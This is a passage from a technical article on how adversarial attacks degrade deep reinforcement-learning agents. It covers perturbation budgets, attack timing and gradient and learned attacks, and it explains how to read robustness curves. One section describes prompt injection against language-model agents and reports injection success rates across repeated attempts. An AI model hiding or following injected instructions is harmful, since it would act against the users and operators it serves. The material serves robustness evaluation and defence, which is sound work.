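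Values of the threshold β also can't be compared directly across agents. DQN estimates a value for each action, so the attacker first converts these values to probabilities with a softmax function. Two actions worth 2 and 1 get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, a gap of 0.46. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the values become 20 and 10 and the gap is almost 1, although the policy's behaviour hasn't changed. The share of steps attacked is therefore better to report than β.

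Lin and colleagues also tested an attacker that perturbs observations over consecutive steps to steer the agent to a chosen state. The attacker learns to predict future frames, samples 2,000 action sequences and refines the most promising ones into a plan. It then perturbs each observation so that the agent takes the next planned action. In three of the five games, the agent reached the chosen state more than 70% of the time over runs of fewer than 40 steps. In the other two, Seaquest and Chopper Command, enemies appeared at random, which made future frames harder to predict.

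As recently as 2025, *Sharpening the Spear* capped the number of attacked steps in its attacks on driving policies, partly because fewer perturbations take less computation.

### How few steps are enough

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, made the number of perturbed steps the thing to measure. They start from the adversarial regret, which is the return without an attack minus the return with one, and define two quantities:

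- Resilience is the smallest number of perturbed steps that causes the largest possible regret.
- Robustness is the largest regret that an attacker can cause with a fixed number of perturbed steps. A lower regret means a more robust policy.

Their notation can be confusing because they use epsilon for the regret rather than for perturbation size, which doesn't appear in their test. They assume that every perturbation succeeds, so whenever the attacker acts, the policy takes the action with the lowest estimated value. This separates the timing of attacks from whether a small change to the observation can produce a given action. An attacker with a limited perturbation size could not always force the worst action, so the best such attacker would need at least as many steps as one without that limit.

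The task was CartPole, in which the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The policy scores 1 point per step for up to 500 steps, and the episode ends early if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves too far. The attacker was itself a reinforcement-learning agent that decided at each step whether to intervene. It lost 1 point for each intervention and gained, at the end, the number of points the policy had failed to score. Behzadan and Hsu trained one such attacker against each of three policies, which were trained with DQN, A2C and PPO2.

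| Victim policy | Steps perturbed, no cap | Regret, no cap | Regret with five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.95 | 491.2 | 462.5 |
| PPO2 | 7.72 | 490.5 | 268.2 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 488.2 | 224 |

Without a cap on the number of attacked steps, the three policies look almost equally fragile, because seven to nine bad pushes bring the pole down almost at once. With a cap of five, the DQN policy still loses nearly all its reward and survives for about 38 steps, while the A2C policy lasts for about 276. A cap of ten would not have shown this difference, because the attackers needed fewer than ten steps.

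The five-step figures are rougher than the others because they come from the attackers' training runs, and the cap of five was enforced only by raising the penalty from 1 point to 5 for each intervention beyond the fifth. Against the A2C policy, an attacker could gain more than 250 points of regret by making three or four extra interventions, so a fully trained attacker would have had good reason to break the cap. The ranking also applies only to these three trained policies, and retraining the same algorithms could change it.

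When an attack ends an episode early, the share of steps perturbed depends heavily on which steps are counted. A regret of 491 means that the episode lasted about nine steps, and the attacker perturbed seven of them. That is nearly 80% of the steps that took place, but only 1.4% of the 500 that would have taken place without the attack. For tasks that can end early, the number of perturbed steps is easier to interpret than either percentage.

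Behzadan and Hsu found that their attackers concentrated on the first steps of an episode, which they took to contradict Lin and colleagues' assumption that attacks work best near the end. The evidence for a contradiction is weak because the attacked episodes lasted only nine to twelve steps on average, which left few late steps to attack. Lin and colleagues' rule also depends on how strongly the policy prefers one action, regardless of when in the episode that occurs.

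### Early frames, late frames and gaps

A more direct test of timing keeps the number of perturbed frames fixed and varies when they occur. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this for world-model agents, which learn to predict how their environment will develop. These agents compress each image into an internal state, combine it with what they remember, and carry the result forward to the next step. A perturbed image can therefore affect decisions after the attacker has stopped.

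The benchmark covers four agents from the Dreamer family and 20 simulated tasks, ten in which a robot arm handles objects and ten from the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes walking and balancing. The attacker sees the whole network and may change each pixel by up to epsilon. It follows gradients towards one of five objectives:

- Policy divergence moves the probabilities of the agent's actions away from those it would have with the true image.
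- Policy entropy makes the agent's choice of action as random as possible.
- Value suppression lowers the agent's own estimate of how well it is doing.
- Latent drift pushes the internal state away from the one the true image would produce.
- Dynamics consistency widens the gap between the state the agent infers from the image and the one it predicted from the past.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues ran a one-step and a ten-step version of the attack for each objective, with 20 episodes per setting. Of the 80 pairs of agent and task, value suppression did the most damage in 32, policy entropy in 28, policy divergence in 12 and the other two objectives in four each. A test with any single objective would therefore have missed the most harmful one in most pairs.

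They tested attack timing on four of the Control Suite tasks, at epsilons of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. The table below gives the results for the agent R2-Dreamer. Each figure is the area under the degradation curve divided by the area for a perfect score at every epsilon, so a lower figure means more damage.

| Frames attacked | Share | Random noise | Mean of the five attacks | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
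| Every frame | 100% | 0.912 | 0.515 | 0.581 |
| First half | 50% | 0.935 | 0.712 | 0.749 |
| Second half | 50% | 0.936 | 0.782 | 0.808 |
| Every second frame | 50% | 0.922 | 0.740 | 0.771 |
| Every fourth frame | 25% | 0.954 | 0.934 | 0.937 |
| Every sixth frame | 17% | 0.962 | 0.953 | 0.955 |

The published average counts random noise as a sixth attack. Noise does little harm, so including it makes the agent look more robust, especially where the five real attacks are strongest. When every frame is attacked, including noise raises the average from 0.515 to 0.581. The fourth column excludes noise.

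Attacks on the first half of an episode, the second half and every second frame all perturb the same number of frames, yet their scores range from 0.712 to 0.782. All five attacks harmed R2-Dreamer more in the first half than in the second. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute this mainly to memory, because early false images corrupt the internal state that later decisions depend on. They also note that a late attack has less of the episode left to affect.

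That second reason would apply even to an agent with no memory, because a walking robot that an attack knocks over at step 200 loses reward until it gets up again. To isolate the effect of memory, researchers could replace the agent's internal state halfway through the episode with one computed from true images, while leaving the robot's body where it is. If the agent then recovered faster, memory would account for the difference.

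The damage falls quickly as the gaps between attacks grow. R2-Dreamer probably scored close to 0.96 without any attack, judging by its score when random noise hit only every sixth frame. On that assumption, attacking every second frame did about half the damage of attacking every frame, and attacking every fourth frame did less than a tenth. Zhang, Tan and colleagues suggest that the true images arriving between attacks help correct the agent's internal state.

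Lin and colleagues matched the effect of a full attack by attacking only a quarter of the steps, but in *ARB4WM* attacking a quarter of the frames achieved almost nothing. The two results don't conflict, because the agents, tasks and attacks all differ, but the attack schedules are an obvious possible explanation for the difference. Lin and colleagues' attacker waited for steps at which the policy strongly preferred some actions over others, whereas the *ARB4WM* attacker struck at regular intervals. A different choice of frames might reduce the return further, so a fixed schedule gives only an upper estimate of the worst-case return for a given share of attacked frames.

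By the same logic, an attacker with access to every second frame can always do at least as much harm as one with access to every fourth, because the first attacker's frames include all of the second's. Neither schedule contains the other when we compare the first half with the second half, or every fourth frame with every sixth, so which does more harm depends on the agent and the task.

Some attacks start partway through an episode, so the starting step is another setting to report. *CIVA* (2026), which presents an attack on world-model agents that act from images, lists this step separately from the limit on how much each pixel can change.

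### One budget for the whole episode

A cap on the number of steps still treats all perturbed steps alike. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead give the attacker a single budget $B$ for the episode, for which they can prove lower bounds on the return. If $\delta_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, the attacker must satisfy

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \;\le\; B .$$

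The attacker may divide this budget in any way. In Pong, for example, it can use most of the budget when the ball approaches the paddle.

For Walker2d, an $\ell_\infty$ epsilon of 0.05 allows an $\ell_2$ change of up to 0.206 at each step. Over 1,000 steps that comes to 0.206 × √1,000, or about 6.5. An attacker who spends the same total on only $k$ steps can make each perturbation √(1,000/k) times as large:

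| Steps perturbed | $\ell_2$ change at each | Change per reading, if equal across all 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.206 | 0.05 |
| 250 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 1.03 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.06 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 1.58 |

The last column is in standard deviations. Concentrating the budget on a quarter of the steps doubles the change at each of those steps, and concentrating it on ten shifts every reading at those ten by half a standard deviation.

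Kumar and colleagues add the squares of the perturbations' lengths, so a large perturbation uses a disproportionate share of the budget, and an attacker who uses a quarter of the steps can make each change only twice as large. If a test added the lengths themselves, the total would be 206, and the same attacker could make each change four times as large. An episode budget therefore needs a stated rule for combining steps as well as a norm for each step.

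Every attack that stays within 0.206 per step for 1,000 steps also stays within the episode budget of 6.5, so the worst-case return under the episode budget is no higher than under the per-step limit, and it may be much lower. How much an attacker should concentrate the budget on a few steps depends on the task. For a walking robot, the most harmful plan probably lies between a single huge error and a tiny error at every step. The huge error produces only one bad torque, which the motors limit anyway, and the robot may recover from it, while the tiny errors may never change the action enough to matter.

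Kumar and colleagues study policies that add random noise to their own observations as a defence. They show that in the worst combination of policy and environment, the attacker spends its entire budget on one number in the first observation, so a general guarantee has to cover that case.

The two kinds of budget also allow different total perturbations in short episodes. Under a per-step epsilon of 0.206, the maximum total grows for as long as the robot stays up. It is 0.206 × √100, or about 2.1, for a policy that falls at step 100, and 6.5 for one that lasts all 1,000 steps. An episode budget of 6.5 allows the same total against both policies. Against the weaker one, the attacker could use it all in the first 100 steps, with a change of 0.65 at each step.

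Other budgets restrict how a perturbation may change from one step to the next. Suppose the attacker may shift a sensor reading by up to 0.05. It could add 0.05 at every step, as a badly calibrated sensor might, or alternate between +0.05 and −0.05. Epsilon is 0.05 in both cases, but the perturbation stays constant in the first and changes by 0.10 at each step in the second.

*TCRL* (2026), a method for training agents under safety constraints, limits this difference, but the limit grows at each step by a constant α times the size of the previous perturbation. If the limit starts at 0.02, α is 0.1 and every perturbation has size 0.05, the limit rises by 0.005 per step and reaches 0.10 after 16 steps. Two perturbations of size 0.05 cannot differ by more than 0.10, so the limit has no effect from then on. Reporting only the starting value would therefore make the attacker seem far more constrained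 than it was for most of the episode.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker may also get to try again in a new episode. Suppose an attack makes a robot fall in 1% of episodes. The average return hardly changes, but an attacker who needs only one fall will care about the chance of at least one in 100 episodes.

If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

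$$1 - (1-p)^k .$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the attacker succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, which is about 63% when $p$ is 1% and $k$ is 100. But an average success rate of 1% can also arise because the attack always works from 1% of starting positions and never from the rest. Repeating the attack from the same position then doesn't help, and the share of positions from which the attacker ever succeeds stays at 1% regardless of the number of attempts.

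Real cases usually fall in between. If the attack succeeds 2% of the time from half the positions and never from the others, the average is again 1%, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeds in about 43% of cases. For a given average, independent attempts succeed in the most cases when every case is equally vulnerable, because each extra attempt adds less in a case that the attacker has probably already broken. This assumes that the attacker doesn't learn from its failures, and one that does can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

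Tests of language-model agents, which read text and use software tools to carry out tasks, often set the attacker's budget as the number of different prompt injections it may try. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Testers count attempts because there is no agreed way to measure a small change to text, as there is with the brightness of a pixel.

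Anthropic published such a measurement in July 2026 in its system card for Claude Opus 5. The test used 1,130 injections, chosen because they worked well across models, from a public competition with 28 scenarios. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have had such safeguards. The last column below is calculated from the single-attempt rate using the formula for independent attempts.

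| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

All three measured rates at 15 attempts are below the rate calculated by assuming that attempts are independent, as one would expect if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

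Another test in the same document shows this more clearly. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which Claude Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. With the model's extended reasoning on and no additional safeguards, 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had independently had that same chance of success, the attacker would have been expected to succeed at least once in about nine scenarios.

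## Why performance falls slowly, suddenly or not at all as epsilon grows

A typical degradation curve starts with a plateau, where small perturbations barely reduce performance. It then falls steeply, often over a narrow range of epsilon, and ends at a floor, where increasing epsilon reduces performance no further. Many measured curves lack one of these parts. A sweep may stop before the floor or start beyond the plateau.

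### Why small perturbations may do nothing

An Atari policy trained with DQN takes the action with the highest estimated value. A small change to the screen shifts all the estimates slightly, but the policy chooses a different action only if that action's estimate becomes the highest.

Suppose "up" is worth 2.0 and "down" is worth 1.8, and let $g$ be the gradient of the difference between them with respect to the observation. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker can shrink the gap of 0.2 by about $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. If $\|g\|_1$ is 10, the policy's choice changes at an epsilon of about 0.02. The gap and the gradient vary between states, so the share of states in which the attacker can change the action rises with epsilon. The return starts to fall only when those states include some in which the choice of action affects the return.

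The plateau can be very short. When Zhang and colleagues attacked undefended DQN policies with an epsilon of 1/255, a single brightness level, the Pong score fell from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst, and the Freeway score fell from 34 to 0. On Pong, a sweep in steps of 1/255 would show the clean return and then the lowest possible score at the first step, with no plateau or slope. Robust training can make the plateau much longer.

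A walking robot's torques vary continuously with its observation, so nearly every perturbation changes the action a little. One can measure the change with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For a DQN policy, it stays at 0 until the preferred action changes and then jumps to 1. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to its action, Zhang and colleagues show that it grows in proportion to $d/\sigma$ while $d$, the shift in the average action, is small. A shift of 0.1σ gives a distance of about 0.04. (Their published coefficient would give 0.08, which is twice the value under the usual definition.)

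A continuous policy's curve can still start nearly flat. If the policy's torque is close to the best one for the current state, a small error in either direction lowers the return only slightly, and the drop grows roughly with the square of the error. If an epsilon of 0.01 lowers the return by 5 points, 0.02 lowers it by about 20 and 0.04 by about 80.

### How small chances of falling compound

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step for up to 1,000 steps, a fall ends the episode, and under attack the robot has the same chance $p$ of falling at every step. It gets through the first $t$ steps with probability $(1-p)^t$, so its expected return is

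$$\sum_{t=0}^{999} (1-p)^t = \frac{1-(1-p)^{1000}}{p}.$$

The last column below describes a more forgiving task, in which the robot loses 20 steps' reward after each fall and then carries on.

| Chance of falling per step | Expected return if a fall ends the episode | Episodes with no fall | Expected return if a fall costs 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 952 | 90% | 998 |
| 0.001 | 632 | 37% | 981 |
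| 0.01 | 100 | 0.004% | 835 |

If the robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step, it loses 90% of its return in the first task and about 16% in the second. If that chance rises tenfold with every extra 0.01 of epsilon, the return in the first task drops from 952 to 100 as epsilon grows by 0.02. This helps explain why Hopper loses more at a small epsilon than HalfCheetah, whose episodes continue after a fall.

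The same policy under the same attack has a smaller critical epsilon in longer episodes. In the first task, the expected return falls to half its maximum when $p$ reaches about 1.6 divided by the number of steps, which is 0.0016 for 1,000 steps and 0.016 for 100.

With a constant $p$, the risk at each step doesn't depend on earlier steps, but an attacker can also make errors in the robot's posture build up. Suppose the robot falls if it leans by more than 0.2 radians, its controller removes 10% of the lean at each step, and the attacker adds $e$ radians per step, always in the same direction. The lean then approaches $10e$. If $e$ is 0.019, the lean levels off at 0.19 and the robot never falls, but if $e$ is 0.021, the lean passes 0.2 at step 29 and the robot falls. Making the error about 10% larger therefore cuts the return from 1,000 to 29.

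Random errors of up to 0.021 in either direction mostly cancel out. They give the lean a standard deviation of about 0.028 radians, so the limit is seven standard deviations away and the robot will almost never reach it. A curve measured with random noise can therefore stay flat at values of epsilon well above the one at which a deliberate attack would make the robot fall.

The controller in this example corrects errors, but some controllers amplify them. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast two nearly identical trajectories separate, to estimate how chaotic trained policies are. With an exponent of 0.05 per step, a difference of 0.001 grows to 1 in about 140 steps. The paper also cites a proof by Wang and colleagues that, when the largest exponent exceeds $-\ln\gamma$ (about 0.01 for a discount factor of 0.99), the return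 can be a fractal function of the policy's parameters. That proof concerns changes to the network rather than to its observations. But if observation errors grow in the same way, even a very small epsilon can change the whole episode, and the curve may have no plateau.

### Falls and returns on two four-legged robots

In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) attacked walking policies for two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, and measured the robots' falls as well as their rewards. An episode ends after 400 steps (four seconds), or earlier if any part of the robot other than a foot touches the ground. The reward is mainly for forward speed, with a small penalty for torque.

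The STAR attack takes the direction of each perturbation from the policy's gradient, as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does. It also uses reinforcement learning to train a network that selects which readings get the larger changes. The network's reward is the negative of the robot's reward. The network mostly targeted body orientation and the front legs, in a repeating pattern that may follow the robot's gait.

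The first three columns of numbers below come from the experiments, with 20 trials per setting. The last two are estimated from the fall rate, assuming the chance of falling is the same at each step.

| Robot and attack | Epsilon | Reward per step | Falls per 100 steps | Estimated steps per episode | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliengo, none | 0 | 0.941 | 0.464 | 182 | 171 |
| Aliengo, random noise | 0.025 | 0.927 | 0.491 | 175 | 162 |
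| Aliengo, FGSM | 0.025 | 0.819 | 0.779 | 123 | 101 |
| Aliengo, STAR | 0.025 | 0.622 | 1.420 | 70 | 44 |
| ANYmal, none | 0 | 1.141 | 0.025 | 381 | 434 |
| ANYmal, random noise | 0.1 | 1.128 | 0.029 | 378 | 426 |
| ANYmal, FGSM | 0.1 | 0.947 | 0.330 | 222 | 210 |
| ANYmal, STAR | 0.1 | 0.714 | 0.746 | 127 | 91 |

STAR reduced ANYmal's reward per step by 37%, but ANYmal's estimated return fell by 79% because its episodes were also much shorter. For Aliengo, the figures are 34% and about 75%. A curve of reward per step would therefore look much flatter than a curve of return for the same robot and attack. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* reports both totals and per-step rates for this reason.

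Zhang, Duan and colleagues give ANYmal's loss of reward per step as 45%, but they divided the loss by Aliengo's clean reward of 0.941 instead of ANYmal's 1.141.

The estimated episode lengths are rough because a robot's chance of falling probably varies during an episode. But they fit the one attacked ANYmal run that the researchers show frame by frame, in which the robot becomes unstable after about 1.2 seconds (120 steps) and has collapsed by 1.5 seconds (150 steps). Each fall rate must combine many robots or episodes, because a single episode has a rate of either zero or at least 0.25 falls per 100 steps. Trials of one episode each could not have produced ANYmal's rate of 0.025 without measurable variation between them.

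STAR multiplied ANYmal's fall rate by 30 and Aliengo's by 3, yet the two robots lost similar shares of their estimated returns. Before the attack, Aliengo already fell often enough to cut the expected length of a 400-step episode by more than half, so it started on the steep part of its curve, while ANYmal started close to its maximum. Because the attacks used different epsilons, these results don't allow a fair comparison of the two robots' robustness.

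Testing only two perturbation sizes per robot can't show where performance starts to fall steeply. In a separate sweep, Zhang, Duan and colleagues found that as epsilon grew, reward and speed dropped and the robots fell more often, under STAR and two other gradient attacks. STAR's advantage was especially large on Aliengo at an epsilon of 0.035.

### A bound on the lost return

A theorem limits how much return an attacker can remove, given how far the attack shifts the policy's actions. Zhang and colleagues published a version in 2020, and in September 2026 Andam and colleagues corrected its constant. Their version is

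$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}) \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\bar D .$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the clean discounted return, $J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})$ is the return under the best attacker, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward in one step. The term $\bar D$ is the total variation distance between the clean and attacked action distributions, averaged over the states that the policy visits without an attack.

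The proof treats the attacked policy as a second policy and adds up two kinds of loss:

- Different actions earn different rewards in the states the policy already visits, which costs at most $2R_{\max}\bar D/(1-\gamma)$.
- Different actions also lead to different states later on, which costs at most $2\gamma R_{\max}\bar D/(1-\gamma)^2$.

Their sum simplifies to the bound above. The 2020 proof left out the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the first loss. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, the correction changes the constant from 19,802 to 20,000, so it makes little practical difference.

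A constant of 20,000 makes the bound very loose, because a policy that earns 1 per step has a discounted return of only 100. If rewards can't be negative, the attacker can't remove more than 100, so the bound adds information only when $\bar D$ is below 0.005. A DQN policy would have to keep the same action in more than 99.5% of the states it visits, weighted by the discount. For a policy with Gaussian noise, the average action could shift by only about 0.0125σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The robot may well still walk normally after a shift that small, so the bound can't predict where the steep fall begins. With a discount factor of 0.999, the limit on $\bar D$ is ten times stricter.

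The bound has to be this large because in some tasks a single wrong action can lose a lot of reward. Suppose an attack makes the policy take a wrong action with probability 0.001 per step, so $\bar D$ is 0.001 and the bound allows a loss of 20. If a wrong action ends the episode, the return falls from 100 to 91, a loss of 9. If it loses only that step's reward, the return falls by 0.1. The formula doesn't include how much a mistake reduces the return, so the bound must hold in both cases.

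According to Andam and colleagues, training methods generally avoid using such constants directly because doing so would put too much weight on robustness and too little on performing the task.

### The floor and other flat stretches

For policies that choose one action for each observation, Andam and colleagues define the set of actions an attacker can cause in a given state as every action the policy takes for some observation within epsilon of the true one. This set never shrinks as epsilon grows, and it stops growing once it includes every action the policy ever takes. After that, a larger epsilon doesn't help the attacker, and worst-case performance stops falling.

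The floor can be lower than the return from acting at random. A random policy sometimes picks a good action, whereas an unlimited attacker can make the trained policy choose the most harmful action it would take under any observation, at every step. This is why the best policy in the three-state toy problem has a lower floor than the coin-flipping policy. The attacker still can't induce an action that the policy never takes, so false observations can't make a car reverse if its policy never reverses.

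The level at which the return stops falling also depends on the rewards. A robot that earns 1 per step until it falls keeps the reward it earned before the fall. In HalfCheetah, the return can drop below zero because rewards can be negative. At an epsilon of 0.15, the return of one policy that Andam and colleagues tested fell from 5,666 to −89.

In some tests, how far performance falls depends more on another attack setting than on epsilon. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested robots controlled by several agents, some of which the attacker could corrupt. On a HalfCheetah task, agents trained with the MACPO method had reward and safety cost that fluctuated within a similar range once epsilon passed 0.04. For agents trained with another method, MAPPO-Lag, the reward curves were fairly flat at every epsilon tested. Corrupting more agents mattered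 more than small changes in epsilon.

A performance floor could explain the flat part of the MACPO curve. Once the attacker can make one agent take any action in its repertoire, raising epsilon does no further damage, but corrupting a second agent does. The MAPPO-Lag curves could also be plateaus, and for either algorithm the attack may have failed to find better perturbations.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues suggest that a perturbation can be too large to work, because the policy may mistake the false observation for a different situation and choose an action that evades the attack. This could happen with a fixed attack recipe, but the effect can't raise the worst-case return. Their theorem doesn't support the suggestion, because it relies on the sum, over all actions, of the attacked probability minus the clean one. That sum is always zero, since each set of probabilities adds up to 1.

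### When the average describes no actual episode

A smooth curve can be the average of many sudden collapses. Suppose a robot scores 4,000 if it stays up and 400 if it falls early, and each starting position has its own epsilon at which the robot begins to fall. If these thresholds are spread evenly between 0.04 and 0.08, the mean return drops linearly, from 3,100 at 0.05 to 2,200 at 0.06 and 1,300 at 0.07. At each of these sizes, the robot walks perfectly from some positions and collapses from the others, but a reader who saw only the means might conclude that it walks a little worse from all of them.

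The spread of returns can reveal such a split. The Walker2d policy that Andam and colleagues trained with a plain smoothness penalty had a clean return of 6,129. Under one of their learned attacks, the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of episodes) was 401, with a standard deviation of 2,097. A standard deviation about five times the mean suggests that some episodes scored far from 401.

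The gap between the ordinary mean and the interquartile mean could be explained if about 16% of episodes still scored 6,129 and the rest scored 401. The ordinary mean would then be about 1,320, more than three times the interquartile mean of 401, which excludes the best quarter of episodes and therefore every episode that scored 6,129. Other mixtures could produce the same two means, so checking this explanation would require the individual returns or the share of episodes in which the robot stays up.

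## How the attack algorithm changes the curve, and how to spot a failed attack

A policy can have a nearly flat degradation curve under a weak attack and a steep one under a strong attack, even at the same epsilon and exposure. Attacks differ in their objective, planning horizon and compute requirements. A high return may be due to a robust policy or a poor attack. The curve alone isn't enough to tell which, but a few checks can expose many poor attacks.

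### Random noise

The simplest attack changes each reading by a random amount between −ε and ε. The attacker needs no knowledge of the policy and almost no computation.

Random noise rarely comes close to the worst perturbation because its effects on different readings mostly cancel out. If a policy is equally sensitive to all $n$ of its readings and the perturbation is small, pushing every reading in its most harmful direction has about $\sqrt{3n}$ times the effect of typical random noise. That is about 7 times for the 17 readings of Walker2d and about 290 times for the 28,224 inputs of an Atari policy. Sun and colleagues compared attacks on Atari agents in 2021. At an epsilon of 0.0002, about a twentieth of one grey level, random noise left a DQN agent with a perfect Pong score of 21, while their strongest attack reduced it to −21, the lowest possible score.

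*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing image classifiers, gives another reason not to rely on random tests. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly.

A random-noise curve is still worth plotting, because any attack that does less harm than noise has failed. One of the deliberate attacks in the 2020 Walker2d experiments failed in this way.

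### One-step and iterated gradient attacks

A gradient attack needs a loss $L$, a number that the attacker tries to raise at the current step. Huang and colleagues used a loss that rises as the policy's preferred action becomes less likely. For policies that output torques, a common loss is the difference between the policy's action distributions for the true and false observations. Sun and colleagues call this MaxDiff.

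FGSM, the one-step attack that Huang and colleagues used, computes the gradient only at the true observation $s$ and moves every reading by the full epsilon. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient after each one:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_k)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any reading that is more than $\epsilon$ from its true value back to that limit. The search starts at $s$ or at a random point within that limit.

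FGSM works well if the loss keeps rising in the direction of the first gradient. Suppose instead that the policy's torque is worst when the knee angle it receives is 0.03 too high, and larger errors do less harm. With an epsilon of 0.05, FGSM skips the worst error and goes straight to 0.05. PGD with steps of 0.01 reaches 0.03 and stays close to it. FGSM would do more damage with an epsilon of 0.03 than with 0.05, so its degradation curve could rise even though the policy is no more robust to larger perturbations.

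The random start matters for MaxDiff because the gradient is zero at the true observation. The two action distributions are identical there, so their difference is at its minimum, and an attacker who starts at that point has no direction to follow.

The optimiser can also affect the agent's score, even when the loss stays the same. Sun and colleagues tested Huang and colleagues' loss with and without momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. Across 13 combinations of Atari game and agent, the version with momentum left the agent with a lower average score in 12 and the same score in one.

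### Attacks that use a critic

Making the preferred action less likely does little harm if the second-best action is almost as good. A critic-based attacker addresses this problem with a critic, a network that estimates the return the policy will collect after taking a given action in a given state. The attacker searches the perturbation ball for the observation that makes the policy choose the action with the lowest estimated value.

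DQN agents already contain such a critic, because they choose actions by estimating each action's value. Sun and colleagues call the attack that uses this critic MinQ. On the game RoadRunner, MinQ cut a DQN agent's average score from 46,278 to 5,765, while the attack on the preferred action cut it to 17,012. On Pong, MinQ was the weaker attack, leaving a score of 14, while the other attack left −10.

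The critic of a PPO agent estimates the value of states but not of individual actions, so the attacker can't use it to find the most harmful torque. Robust Sarsa trains a new critic to estimate action values from the victim's actions and their results. The training also encourages the critic to give similar values to similar actions, which makes its gradients more reliable. The attacker then uses this critic in the same way as the MinQ attack.

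### Why a per-step attack can miss the lowest return

A critic usually estimates future rewards as if nobody would attack the policy again after the current step, so it gives the attacker limited foresight.

Suppose a robot is walking along a path beside a drop. At each step, an attacker can make it stumble and lose 2 points, or make it move towards the edge and lose 1. A robot at the edge always steps back safely if the attacks stop, so the critic rates the stumble as more harmful. An attacker who follows the critic makes the robot stumble ten times in ten steps and lose 20 points. An attacker who plans ahead moves the robot to the edge, then attacks again to make it fall, and the robot loses the remaining 100 points of the episode.

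The critic's values in this example are perfectly accurate, and the attacker already solves each step's problem exactly, so more gradient steps wouldn't help. The attacker needs to optimise the return of the whole episode under continued attack.

### Attackers that must be trained

SA-RL, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker network that takes the true state as input and outputs a perturbation. The attacker doesn't need access to the internals of the victim's network. In principle, the best such attacker reduces the victim's return to its worst-case value.

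The difficulty is the number of values the attacker must choose at each step, which is 17 for Walker2d, 111 for Ant and 28,224 for the Atari policies. With limited training, SA-RL left the Pong agent's score at 20, almost the same as with no attack.

Sun and colleagues designed PA-AD to make this search smaller. It has two parts:

1. The director, a trained network, sees the true state and chooses how the victim's action should change.
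2. The actor, which requires no training, uses the victim's gradients to find an observation within epsilon that causes that change as far as possible.

On Atari, PA-AD's director chooses among at most 18 actions instead of setting thousands of pixels. With the same number of training steps as SA-RL, PA-AD reduced the Pong score to −21, but the attacker must have access to the victim's network.

Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director and an actor that solves its problem exactly together form an optimal attacker. In practice, training may not find the best director, and the actor they use takes only a single FGSM step.

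The table below gives their results for undefended PPO agents, averaged over 50 episodes.

| Task and epsilon | No attack | Random noise | MaxDiff | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
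| Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

On Walker2d, testing with only random noise and MaxDiff would put the critical epsilon, at which the return falls to half its clean value, above 0.05. The other three attacks show that it is at most 0.05.

Stronger attacks matter even more for defended policies. Sun and colleagues also tested an Ant policy trained with the smoothness penalty from Zhang and colleagues (2020). Its return was 4,292 without an attack and no lower than 2,511 under the four older attacks, so it appeared to keep more than half its performance. PA-AD reduced the return to −1,296.

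The newest attack is not always the strongest. A Hopper policy that Sun and colleagues trained against PA-AD scored 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL. Another, trained against SA-RL, scored 1,772 under SA-RL but only 1,232 under PA-AD. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it, because the defence may have adapted to that specific attack. Testing these policies that way would have overstated the first one's lowest known return by 992 and the second's by 540.

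### What 2,328 attackers found

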